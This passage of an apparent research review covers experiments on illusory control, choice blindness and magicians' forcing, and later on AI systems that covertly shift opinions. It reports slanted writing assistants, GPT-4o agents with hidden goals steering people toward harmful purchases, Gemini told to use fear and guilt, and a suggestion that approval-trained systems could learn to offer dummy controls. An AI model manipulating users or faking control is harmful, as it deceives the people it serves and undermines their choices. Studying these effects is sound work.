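Neither the swap button nor the random feed without a slider made much difference to satisfaction. The button tested whether people simply liked clicking, and the random feed tested whether they liked shuffled posts. The largest gap in satisfaction between any two versions was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, whereas the dummy slider in the 2018 study had added about one point.

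People who used a slider were slightly more satisfied, apparently because they felt more in control. Using the dummy slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. This fits the explanation that people see what they expect, but the evidence is indirect. Only 30% of those who had a slider chose to use it, and they may have differed from the others in ways the researchers' statistical adjustments missed. The researchers also deliberately did not ask about expectations, because asking can change them.

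Follow-up experiments, which brought the number of people browsing their own Twitter feeds to 123, also found little effect on satisfaction. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been larger in 2018 because that feed showed only ten posts at a time. Moving even a random slider brought up new posts, while people in the later experiments could find more by scrolling. If they are right, the random slider in the 2018 study gave people some real control over how many posts they saw, but none over how popular those posts were.

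In *Out of Control?*, Moeller, Löcherbach and colleagues (2023) had 248 people try a news recommender. Those who could adjust its settings felt more in control but were no more satisfied, and they rarely used the settings.

Mitelut and colleagues suggest that a system trained on people's approval might learn to give them a feeling of control instead of real control. Such training would favour dummy controls only if people approved of a system more when it had them. In the larger and more recent experiments, the increase in approval was small or absent, though it could be larger for other kinds of control or over longer periods.

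### Pressing play

A control can work perfectly and still leave the main decision to the system. In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) built a browser extension that changed how TikTok presents videos. Normally each video starts automatically and the feed never ends. The extension could make users tap to start each video, press "load more" after a fixed number of videos, or do both.

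Twenty people aged 21 to 28 used all four versions with their own accounts, in varying orders. The researchers interrupted each session after 4 to 12 minutes. Participants then estimated how long it had lasted and completed an 11-item questionnaire about their sense of agency.

| Version | Average agency score | Average overestimate of session length |
|---|---|---|
| Standard feed | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
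| Load more | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Tap to play | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
| Both changes | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

Tapping to play raised the agency score significantly, with or without the "load more" button, but the button alone did not. Monge Roffarello and De Luca caution that the sample was small, that participants had similar backgrounds, and that the result may depend on how much effort each change required. Participants could also see which version they were using, and some may have guessed that the extra tap was supposed to make them feel more in control.

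The tap gave people real control over whether a video played, but TikTok's algorithm still chose which video came next. The questionnaire measured a general feeling of agency, so more control over playback could raise the score without giving people any more say in which videos they were shown.

The time estimates were meant to capture how people felt during the session, but they are hard to interpret. People absorbed in something enjoyable usually underestimate how much time has passed. These participants overestimated it, perhaps because they had seen so many unrelated videos. A smaller error might therefore reflect a calmer session rather than more agency.

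People do not always want to fix a low sense of agency. Participants generally preferred the "load more" button to tapping for every video, and one said they opened TikTok "to let myself be carried along". In one of the chocolate experiments, 69% of those who could either pick a chocolate or have one picked at random left it to chance.

### Two hands on one mouse

The experiments above changed what a person's action could do. In other experiments, someone else secretly performed the action. In Wegner and Wheatley's shared-mouse experiment (*Apparent Mental Causation*, 1999), the confederate left the stopping to the participant on some trials. On others, the confederate followed instructions heard through headphones and stopped the cursor on a particular picture, such as a swan. The participant heard the word "swan" at some point before or just after the stop.

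Participants rated their intention to make these forced stops at 52 out of 100 on average, almost the same as the 56 they gave their own stops. Ratings were higher when participants heard the word within a few seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after. Wegner's theory of apparent mental causation predicts this effect of timing.

Participants rated their intention instead of saying who had stopped the mouse, so the experiment does not show what share of them noticed the forcing. The main criticism is that a score of 52 is near the middle of the scale, and someone who had no idea who stopped the mouse might reasonably choose it. The result shows that people are bad at telling their own stops from another person's in this unusual situation and that a well-timed word can influence their judgement, but not that they were convinced they had made the forced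 stops.

### Measuring agency with a clock

Since ratings depend on how people interpret the question, many researchers use a measure that doesn't involve asking people about agency. In *Voluntary Action and Conscious Awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) had participants watch a rapidly moving clock hand and press a key whenever they liked. A tone followed a quarter of a second later. Participants reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or heard the tone.

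In one experiment, participants pressed a key and then heard a tone. They judged the key press to be about 15 milliseconds later and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier than when each event occurred alone, so the two seemed closer together. Researchers call this effect intentional binding, and many have treated it as a sign of the sense of agency. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart.

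Other researchers dispute that binding depends on intention. In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012), Marc Buehner found similar binding when a machine caused the effect. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019), Suzuki, Lush and colleagues used virtual reality to show people a hand pressing a button when they had neither moved nor intended to. Binding was about as strong as when people pressed the button themselves. On this view, the measure reflects the belief that one event caused another, regardless of who or what caused it. A defender could reply that intention may still add to binding in other tasks, but researchers would then need careful controls before treating a result as evidence of agency.

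A dummy thermostat that hisses as promptly as a working one should produce the same binding, so even a perfect measure of the feeling of control would not distinguish them. The method also needs separate actions with clear effects. Monge Roffarello and De Luca decided against it because scrolling through a feed is too continuous to divide into such actions.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

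In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people notice when they get something they didn't choose. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, an experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

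Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. The figure rose to no more than 26% when the count included people who said afterwards that something had been wrong. Many gave reasons for the choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers call this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness".

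The main criticism is that participants who said nothing may still have noticed the switch. They might have been too polite to mention it, or assumed that they had pointed to the wrong picture. They also had little reason to suspect a scientist of sleight of hand. The reasons they invented make politeness a less convincing explanation, but don't rule it out in every case. The choice between two strangers' faces was also unimportant, and some participants may hardly have preferred one to the other.

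Political opinions are a more demanding test. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall and colleagues asked Swedish voters about issues that divided the two main coalitions before an election, then secretly altered some of the answers. Participants detected no more than 22% of the alterations, and 92% accepted an overall political score based on the altered answers. Some may have cared little about the particular issues, and accepting a score in a survey is easier than voting for another party, so those who accepted it had not necessarily changed sides.

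Accepting an altered answer as one's own can affect what a person thinks later. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found that participants' attitudes moved towards their altered answers, and that some of this change remained a week later. People who had argued for the altered position changed more. Choice blindness can therefore shape people's preferences, partly through their own explanations.

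Something similar may happen when an AI system speaks for a person. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to create agents that would represent their views on household energy. A language model wrote a description of each person from a survey. The participant then corrected the description in an interview, compared the agent's answers with their own, and helped improve the agent where the answers differed too much.

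Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when participants and agents separately answered questions about new situations, their agreement ranged from almost none to complete. The agents gave more similar answers than the people did, expressed strong opinions more often, and never took a neutral position. Whenever an agent and its human took opposite sides on a proposal to slow electric car charging when renewable power was scarce, the agent supported the proposal.

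Participants sometimes adopted the agent's view. One supported a discounted tariff to encourage poorer households to shift their electricity use, partly so that they wouldn't watch television all day. The agent's answer emphasised how difficult shifting their use could be for these households. The participant then said that it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want", although it was quite different from the participant's own answer.

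Fell argues that helping to design an agent can act as an "overtrust engine". Participants saw their own details in the description, worked to improve it and mostly saw answers that ended up agreeing with theirs, but they did not see how similar the agents were. The explanation is plausible, but the study had no comparison group whose agents were made without their help, so it can't show that participation caused the trust. A well-written answer might have impressed people just as much without any part in designing the agent.

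Not all of the mismatches were errors by the agents, also because few participants had settled opinions about energy tariffs, and people often answer such questions differently on different days. Fell accepts that the later survey does not provide a stable correct answer. Unlike the people fooled by the photograph trick, the participant in the tariff example could compare both answers and may have found the agent's point persuasive. If so, the participant learned something, but it would be misleading to say that the agent represented a view it had helped to create.

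### Forced cards

Choice blindness experiments change the result after someone has chosen. Magicians can also influence the choice itself, which they call forcing. In Pailhès and Kuhn's experiment with a row of four cards, the third card's position accounted for about 27 of every 100 choices, though nobody could identify which ones. As far as the experiment can show, no participant noticed the influence.

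In *Influencing Choices with Conversational Primes* (2020), Pailhès and Kuhn tested a trick in which a magician makes gestures that suggest the three of diamonds while asking someone to imagine a playing card. About 18% of people named that card, compared with the roughly 2% expected if every card were equally likely to be chosen. Most people felt their choice was free and couldn't identify what had influenced it. The 2% is only a rough baseline, because some cards are more popular than others even without a trick.

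Other forces are much more reliable. In *Influencing Choice Without Awareness*, Olson and colleagues (2015) had a magician flip through a deck, showing one card for longer than the rest, and ask people to choose one of the cards they saw. People chose that card 98% of the time, and only 9% noticed the influence.

These people still had some control, because naming a different card would have changed the result. A technique called equivoque removes even that. The magician puts two cards on the table and asks the spectator to touch one. If she touches the card he wants her to have, he tells her to keep it. If she touches the other, he discards it, leaving her with the first. In *The Apparent Action Causation* (2020), Pailhès and Kuhn found that people could feel in control of the outcome of this kind of trick, although their choice didn't affect it.

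An online service could do something similar by deciding what an answer means only after the user has given it. For example, a recommender might treat both praise and complaints about a video as reasons to show more videos like it. The user could give either response, but her choice would not affect what she saw next.

The main weakness of forcing experiments is that few people care which card they choose, so making one slightly easier to reach or see can determine their choice. The results show that people may not know why they made an arbitrary choice, but they don't show that a magician could use the same methods to make someone choose a different career.

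### From a few minutes to several years

These experiments reliably show that the control people report can differ from the control they have. The percentages are less useful as forecasts, because participants usually saw a trick only once or a few times, in a situation someone else had arranged, and had little to gain by investigating it. A person who uses a capable system for years would have more chances to detect its tricks, but the system would also have more chances to learn what she notices.

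Suppose a system secretly replaces things a person has chosen, and she has a 13% chance of noticing each replacement. If these chances were independent, she would have about a 94% chance of noticing at least one of 20 replacements, and she might then start checking everything. But the chances may not be independent, because the same inattention could make her miss every replacement. A system that learned from her reactions could also stop making the kinds of replacement she noticed, which a test with a fixed trick would not show.

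Good results may also make the illusion harder to detect. In *Judgment of Contingency in Depressed and Nondepressed Students* (1979), Alloy and Abramson asked students to judge how much control a button gave them over a light. When the light came on often regardless of what they did, nondepressed students tended to overestimate their control. A system that usually gives people what they want could have the same effect. Users could check by sometimes withholding their input and seeing whether the results changed, but few would want to do that with a service that seemed to be working well.

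Higher stakes could make people better or worse at telling real control from apparent control. A person would probably examine a surprising mortgage offer more carefully than a photograph of a stranger. But she might also be less able to judge it, and a mistake might take years to appear. She would also find it hard to compare the result with what would have happened if she had chosen differently, a difficulty that none of the lottery or card experiments included.

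The experiments provide the least evidence about where preferences come from over long periods. A political attitude that remains altered after a week is evidence that a brief deception can have a lasting effect, but researchers can't infer from it the effects of a year of small influences, many of them open and some of them helpful. People might get used to these influences, resist them, or encounter others that cancel them out.

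A longer experiment could at least test dummy controls. Researchers could tell several thousand users of a service that their new setting might or might not work, randomly assign them working or dummy versions, and ask them after a year which they had. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. The warning would probably make participants more watchful than ordinary users, so even a high success rate would not show that people notice dummy controls without a warning.

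## Experiments on what people give up to keep control

People may care about having control even if they can't reliably tell real control from apparent control. People can say that control matters without giving anything up, so economists study what they will give up to keep it.

It is hard to measure how much people value control for its own sake, because control often brings better results. A man who won't let his brother drive may like being at the wheel, or he may think his brother is a bad driver. Economists call the value of control instrumental if it comes from better results, and intrinsic if people would want control anyway. To measure the intrinsic part, researchers have to know what results a person expects with and without control.

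Suppose a woman answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time, her partner answers correctly 70% of the time, and a correct answer from either of them earns her $10. She earns an average of $6 if she answers the question herself and $7 if she leaves it to her partner. If she knows this and still keeps the question, she gives up an average of $1 to keep control. But if she wrongly believes she is right 80% of the time, she expects to gain $1 by keeping it. She keeps the question in both cases, so an observer who doesn't know her beliefs can't tell whether she values control or is overconfident.

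### Pricing a decision right

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) deals with this problem by having people value the same prospects twice, once with a decision attached and once without. In the game, a principal starts with the right to run a project and can hand it over to an agent, whose interests may differ from hers. Whoever runs the project chooses how much effort to put in, and more effort costs more but makes success more likely.

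1. The principal decides how she would run the project if she kept it. This fixes her chance of success and what she could earn.
2. She states the least effort she would accept from the agent. He chooses his effort without seeing her figure. If he meets it, he runs the project, and otherwise she does.
3. Later, she sees two lotteries with no project or decision attached. One has the same chances and payoffs as keeping the project, and the other has those of handing it to an agent who only just meets her minimum. For each lottery, she states the smallest certain payment she would take instead.

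The principal has good reason to state her minimum honestly, because she may lose a project she would rather keep if she sets it too low, or keep one she would rather hand over if she sets it too high. Her minimum should be the point where keeping and delegating are equally attractive to her. If she cares only about payoffs, she should put the same price on the two lotteries.

On average, participants priced the delegation lottery about 17% higher. Suppose a principal priced the lottery for keeping the project at 60 points and the lottery for delegating it at 70. She was indifferent between the two when keeping the project also let her decide, so deciding must have been worth about 10 points to her. Most participants placed a positive value on the decision itself.

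Dislike of risk can't easily explain the gap, since it should affect a principal's choices in both parts of the experiment. Dislike of loss is harder to rule out, because every principal began with the decision right, and people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Some principals may also have asked for slightly more effort than they needed, as people do when bargaining, although the agent never saw the figure. Either tendency would make principals appear to value deciding for its own sake.

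### Betting on oneself

In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants estimated their own and a partner's chances of answering a quiz question correctly, then chose which of the two to bet on. Given those estimates, people who wanted only to maximise their expected earnings would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. Participants did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets. The researchers call this sacrifice the control premium.

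Owens, Grossman and Fackler's working paper (2012) describes an earlier analysis in more detail. Participants looked at each question for 15 seconds before estimating the chances. They later chose between pairs of $20 bets, one on their own answer and one on their partner's. Their estimates were on the screen as they chose, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation for choosing the worse bet.

Participants gave up better odds to keep control mostly when the difference was small. When the two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, though their estimates justified doing so only 53.8% of the time. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, they almost always chose the better bet.

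Participants also varied widely around the average. The researchers analysed the individual choices of 84 participants, and 69 of them behaved as if they had a fixed price for control. By a cautious estimate, 18 of these 69 would pay to rely on themselves, 6 would pay to avoid it, and 45 would do neither. A less cautious estimate raises the first group to 45, because many people bet on themselves when the chances were equal.

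Participants might have been avoiding uncertainty, since they knew more about themselves than about their partners. To test this, the researchers gave some participants extra information, such as the partner's score on another quiz. The average individual premium didn't shrink, but when the researchers pooled all the choices in the best-informed group, almost no premium remained. The researchers attribute this to a few participants who repeatedly bet on their partners against their own estimates. The group had only 26 people, so a few could easily have changed the pooled result.

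The working paper may also understate the premium. To reward honest estimates, the researchers sometimes replaced a bet on a question with a lottery whose odds were known. Someone who would rather rely on herself than on luck could make that replacement less likely by overstating her chance of answering correctly. Betting on herself would then look like a sensible way to make money rather than a preference for control.

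These participants may not have wanted control as such. They answered their quiz questions whichever bets they chose, so they were paying for a link between their own performance and their earnings. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* proposes that people want to be the author of a result. It also cites an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel in which people preferred that others not affect their payoffs. A doctoral thesis, *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), finds that people who value decision rights more tend to have a stronger preference for self-determination, but it finds no significant role for a dislike of paternalism.

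### Algorithms people can adjust

People also keep control of decisions that a machine would make better. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 real students on a maths test. Participants earned more for accurate predictions and could use either their own or a statistical model's. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers varied how much participants who chose the model could change its predictions.

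| Changes allowed | Chose the model, laboratory study | Chose the model, online study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each | not tested | 68% |

In both studies, people who couldn't change the model's predictions made larger errors and earned less, because more of them rejected the model. This alone doesn't show that they gave up money to keep control, since many may have expected to predict better than the model.

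The online study is more informative. If people wanted to adjust the model only to correct its mistakes, they should have been much more likely to use it when they could change a prediction by 10 percentiles than when they could change it by 2. The researchers detected no difference. Participants lost 10 cents of a 50-cent bonus for every additional 5 percentiles of average error, so two-percentile changes could affect their pay by at most 10 cents. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the predictions, but not necessarily more control.

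That is equally useful to people who want a good forecasting tool to be accepted and to people who want acceptance while giving up as little control as possible. In a third study, being able to adjust the model also made people more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

### Handing decisions to newer AI

These people used a simple statistical model, but researchers have since tested systems that act alongside people or on their behalf. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) had 116 people play a cooking game with an AI partner trained by trial and error. In some rounds, participants could tell the partner which tasks to favour or avoid. In others, they saw settings they couldn't change, or saw no settings. The same program ran the partner in every round.

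Participants rated the controllable partner about 1.6 points more effective and 1.4 points more enjoyable than the one with hidden settings, on a 21-point scale and after adjustment for the score. They were also most likely to choose it for a final round. Ratings rose when the partner seemed to follow its settings, and rose more steeply when the participant had chosen them. Being able to choose the settings was therefore not enough to satisfy people, though the researchers only measured how closely the partner seemed to follow its settings and didn't experimentally vary how closely it did.

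McDonald and Gonzalez did not measure how much people would give up for control, but some participants may have given up bonus money for it. Participants earned a bonus for every dish. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one task and discourage another, even though different settings scored as well or better. The researchers suggest that people wanted a predictable partner, but participants may also just not have worked out which settings were best.

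In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied bargaining with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. The 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and the chips were worth different amounts to different players. Everyone played one game with each of three kinds of help. An Advisor suggested moves, a Coach commented on moves the player had planned, and a Delegate moved for the player, who couldn't veto its moves. Players could always ignore the AI and make their own move.

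When asked which they would want in another game, 44% of participants chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none of them. Yet only the Delegate seemed to improve results. Earlier groups without AI had achieved 54% of the best possible total gain, and groups with access to the Delegate achieved about 8 percentage points more. This difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

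The players probably didn't knowingly give up gains to keep control. The instructions did not reveal that the AI bargained better than people, and much of the apparent gain went to the group, including players who hadn't delegated. The AI also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left less time to use the Advisor's suggestions. Players' behavior was less one-sided than their stated preferences. Of those with access to the Delegate, 65% used it for at least one offer, compared with 72% for the Advisor.

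The older pattern therefore holds in part. People still like systems that leave them something to decide, but neither experiment shows how much they would knowingly give up for it. Not every delegation experiment measures this. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) had people choose which of two AI agents would act for them, one working from their written instructions or one working from their past choices. Survey answers in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) suggest that some people would even pay to avoid making decisions.

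### Giving control and taking it away

Control over a quiz or a game lasts an hour at most. In two well-known studies from the 1970s, researchers gave elderly people in institutions more control over parts of their daily lives, then followed their health.

In *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976), Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin studied 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. On one floor, the administrator gave a talk about the residents' responsibility for their own lives, let them choose a plant to look after, and asked which night they wanted to see a film. On the other floor, he stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, the nurses watered the plants, and the staff chose the film night. Three weeks later, the researchers judged that 93% of the first group had improved overall and 71% of the second had declined.

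After 18 months, 7 of the 47 residents in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second. This is the study's most famous result but one of its weakest. Rodin and Langer later published a correction to their statistical test, and a simple comparison of the death rates shows that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time. That calculation also assumes the residents' outcomes were independent, but the researchers had assigned whole floors to the treatments, so a kinder nurse or flu on one floor could have affected dozens of people at once.

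The study also didn't separate real control from beliefs about it. Choosing a plant was a real decision, if a small one, but the administrator told residents that many of them didn't realise how much influence they already had. If the talk produced most of the benefit, the residents were helped by learning about their control rather than by gaining more of it.

Richard Schulz's 1976 experiment compared control with predictability. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups of ten. Students visited three of the groups for about two months. One group decided when the students came and how long they stayed, another was told the schedule in advance, and a third received visits without warning. The fourth group had no visits. The residents who controlled the visits did better than those who had surprise visits or none, but no better than those who only knew the schedule.

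Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported in 1978 that after the visits stopped, the two groups that had benefited declined, while the other two remained fairly stable. People often cite this as evidence that withdrawing control does harm. But residents who had never controlled the visits also declined, so losing a dependable visitor may have been what hurt. With ten people in each group at the start, a few illnesses could also have changed the result. The decline is still a good reason to be cautious about introducing a benefit that will soon end, whether or not control is the important part of it.

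### Separating control from the feeling of it

In most of these experiments, the people who had control also knew they had it, so the results don't show whether they valued the control itself or the feeling of having it. When Bartling and colleagues removed the decision from their lotteries, they removed both the principal's power over the project and any feeling of being in charge, so the 17% premium could reflect the value of either. Owens and colleagues separate a preference for control from mistaken beliefs about the odds, but their participants could also have been paying for either the power or the feeling.

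A better comparison would keep both the results and the feeling of control the same. Suppose a woman ranks ten charities on Monday. On Friday, she sees them in pairs and presses a button to send $5 to one charity in each pair. The button works in half the rounds. In the rest, her press has no effect, and the computer pays the charity she ranked higher on Monday. Unless she changes her mind, the money goes where she wants in every round, and she can't tell in which rounds the button works.

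The researchers explain all this on Monday and ask how much of her fee she would give up to replace one dummy round with a working one, without being told which. If she would pay nothing, she apparently cares only about the results and how it feels to choose. If she would pay something, she may value being able to choose differently, even though she never expects to do so. The researchers could also ask what she would pay to have dummy buttons instead of no buttons, which would help measure how much she values the feeling of choosing.

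The participant might offer money on Monday only in case she changes her mind by Friday. Letting her revise her ranking just before the rounds begin would remove most of that reason. Keeping her feeling of control exactly the same is harder, because she would know roughly how many working rounds she had bought. The researchers would need to ask how much in control she felt on Friday and check that this hardly varied with what she had paid for.

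No published experiment appears to have made this comparison. The 2025 Twitter experiment by Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues came close. It compared a working slider with a dummy one and with none, but it measured how satisfied and in control people felt, not what they would give up for a working slider. Researchers could also extend the test-score experiment by reducing the permitted change from 2 percentiles to none, while leaving a box on the screen that appeared to accept changes. If about 70% of people still chose the model, a dummy adjustment would be enough to get people to accept it. The researchers could then tell them about the dummy and offer the choice again.

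## Experiments in which AI changes what people think or choose

The charity experiment would treat the ranking a woman makes on Monday as her own, even if she had spent Sunday writing about the ten charities with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured three of them. The button would then send money according to preferences the assistant had helped form. Since 2023, researchers have measured how far AI can change opinions and choices in this way, usually by giving people an assistant or chatbot with a slant the researchers chose.

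### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the suggestions favorable to social media for one group and critical of it for the other.

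People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey taken after writing, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Each assistant shifted opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call small. Since the shifts were in opposite directions, the slant must have mattered, not just the presence of an assistant.

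Participants who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned toward the assistant's position, though less than those who wrote quickly. This suggests that the paid participants weren't accepting suggestions only to finish sooner. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and accepted only about 12% whole from the assistant.

Few people seemed to notice the slant. Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion, and 30% of those who didn't, disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". These figures may understate how many noticed, because someone can notice that a suggestion is one-sided and still find it reasonable. About a third of those who shared the assistant's opinion, and about a fifth of the others, thought it had inspired or changed their argument. In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (AIhub, 2023), Mor Naaman,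 one of the researchers, said that co-writing feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid" rather than like persuasion.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), a team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci that included Naaman and Jakesch later tested whether a warning would help. Dolan (2026) describes the two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing and shifted less, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who saw the suggestions but accepted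 none.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards. Opinions in both groups moved towards the assistant's side about as far as those of people who were not told about the bias, while the control group's opinions did not move. Most people who used the assistant called it balanced and denied that it had influenced them.

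Williams-Ceci suggests that the shift may happen because people adjust their opinions to match what they have written, work out what they think by looking at what they wrote, or find the assistant's arguments easier to remember. The first two explanations would fit the experiments on choice blindness, in which people who argued for an altered answer moved further towards it.

### Agents with a hidden goal

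A writing assistant can have a slant that nobody intended, but *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that were trying to steer people. The 233 participants read a description of a fictional user and rated four options. They then talked to an agent for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

Some participants considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker. One option suited the participant's needs and budget. The others were a product that probably didn't exist, one with expensive features the participant hadn't asked for, and a cheap one with a costly subscription. Other participants dealt with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. For them, the best option was to tackle the problem, and the alternatives were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself.

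The researchers instructed a neutral agent to serve the participant's interests. They offered a manipulative agent 100 points for steering the participant to one harmful option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the best option. A third agent had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and received the participant's scores on a short personality test. Each pair of figures below gives the result for purchases first and emotional problems second.

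| Agent | Moved to a harmful option | Found the agent helpful | Mentioned a possible hidden motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% / 12.8% | 97.5% / 87.1% | 0% / 2.5% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% / 42.3% | 86.8% / 86.4% | 13.2% / 8.1% |
| Manipulative with tactics | 59.6% / 41.5% | 78.9% / 75.6% | 28.9% / 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases with the first two agents (35.8% and 62.3%), but the gap is large either way. The researchers didn't ask participants about the possibility, so the last column counts only people who raised it themselves. Others may have suspected it without saying so.

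The list of tactics made little difference, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to sway people. But the agent without the list was also instructed to reason about the participant's beliefs and emotions and to consider the vulnerabilities that went with their personality. An ordinary shopping assistant with a sales target but no such instructions might do much less harm.

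The participants were also choosing for a fictional person, with no money at stake, and there were only about 39 participants for each combination of agent and topic. People might resist more when spending their own savings. But these participants had descriptions of all four options, and the agents could not remove any option, so the manipulative agents got their results by changing what people thought of the options.

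### Manipulative techniques and their success

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues ran a much larger test at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, while others turned over cards with written arguments for one side.

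The model had a covert goal in every conversation. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they did not mention these techniques and told it not to deceive people or invent information. The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the side that the cards or the model favoured.

| Topic | Cards | Model with only a goal | Model told to manipulate |
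|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

When the model was told to manipulate, the odds of switching were 2.1 times as high as with the cards for policies, 3.4 times as high for investments and 1.4 times as high for supplements. Without that instruction, the model did no better than the cards on supplements.

These comparisons measure how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading, not how much it would change the mind of someone who had seen balanced information or none. They can also mislead about which topics are riskiest. Among people who were neutral or already leaned the model's way, the model told to manipulate raised the odds of a much firmer view almost fivefold for investments and hardly at all for supplements. Yet much firmer views were less common after a conversation about investments (49%)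 than after one about supplements (59%). The increases in odds differ because the investment cards made only 17% of views much firmer, while the supplement cards did so for 58%.

The model had less effect on what people did than on what they said. It raised the share who agreed to sign a petition from 34% to 40% when it had instructions to manipulate, and the share who put bonus money into their chosen investment from 52% to 62%. Its effects on political donations and on paying for a supplement trial could have been due to chance.

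Akbulut and colleagues then used another language model to look for eight manipulative techniques in the conversations about policy. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the original model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a goal. However, the model did not change significantly more minds when it had instructions to manipulate.

People were less likely to move towards the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations are hard to interpret, because a model may appeal to guilt when the person is already resisting.

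So the number of manipulative techniques a system uses doesn't reliably predict how many people's minds it will change. The researchers argue that such techniques are harmful even when they fail, because they are meant to bypass a person's reasoning. Success doesn't prove manipulation, since these figures also include people who were persuaded by a good argument.

### AI against expert persuaders

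These results don't show that AI is better at persuasion than people are, because the conversation format may itself be more persuasive than a set of cards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June and later revised, compared AI and human persuaders directly. People in the UK rated their opinion of a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. The AI systems included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

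The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The table gives the average change in opinion compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's lead, in points |
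|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Next, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their results improved by only one point, which could have been due to chance. In a separate experiment, canvassers and an AI system asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

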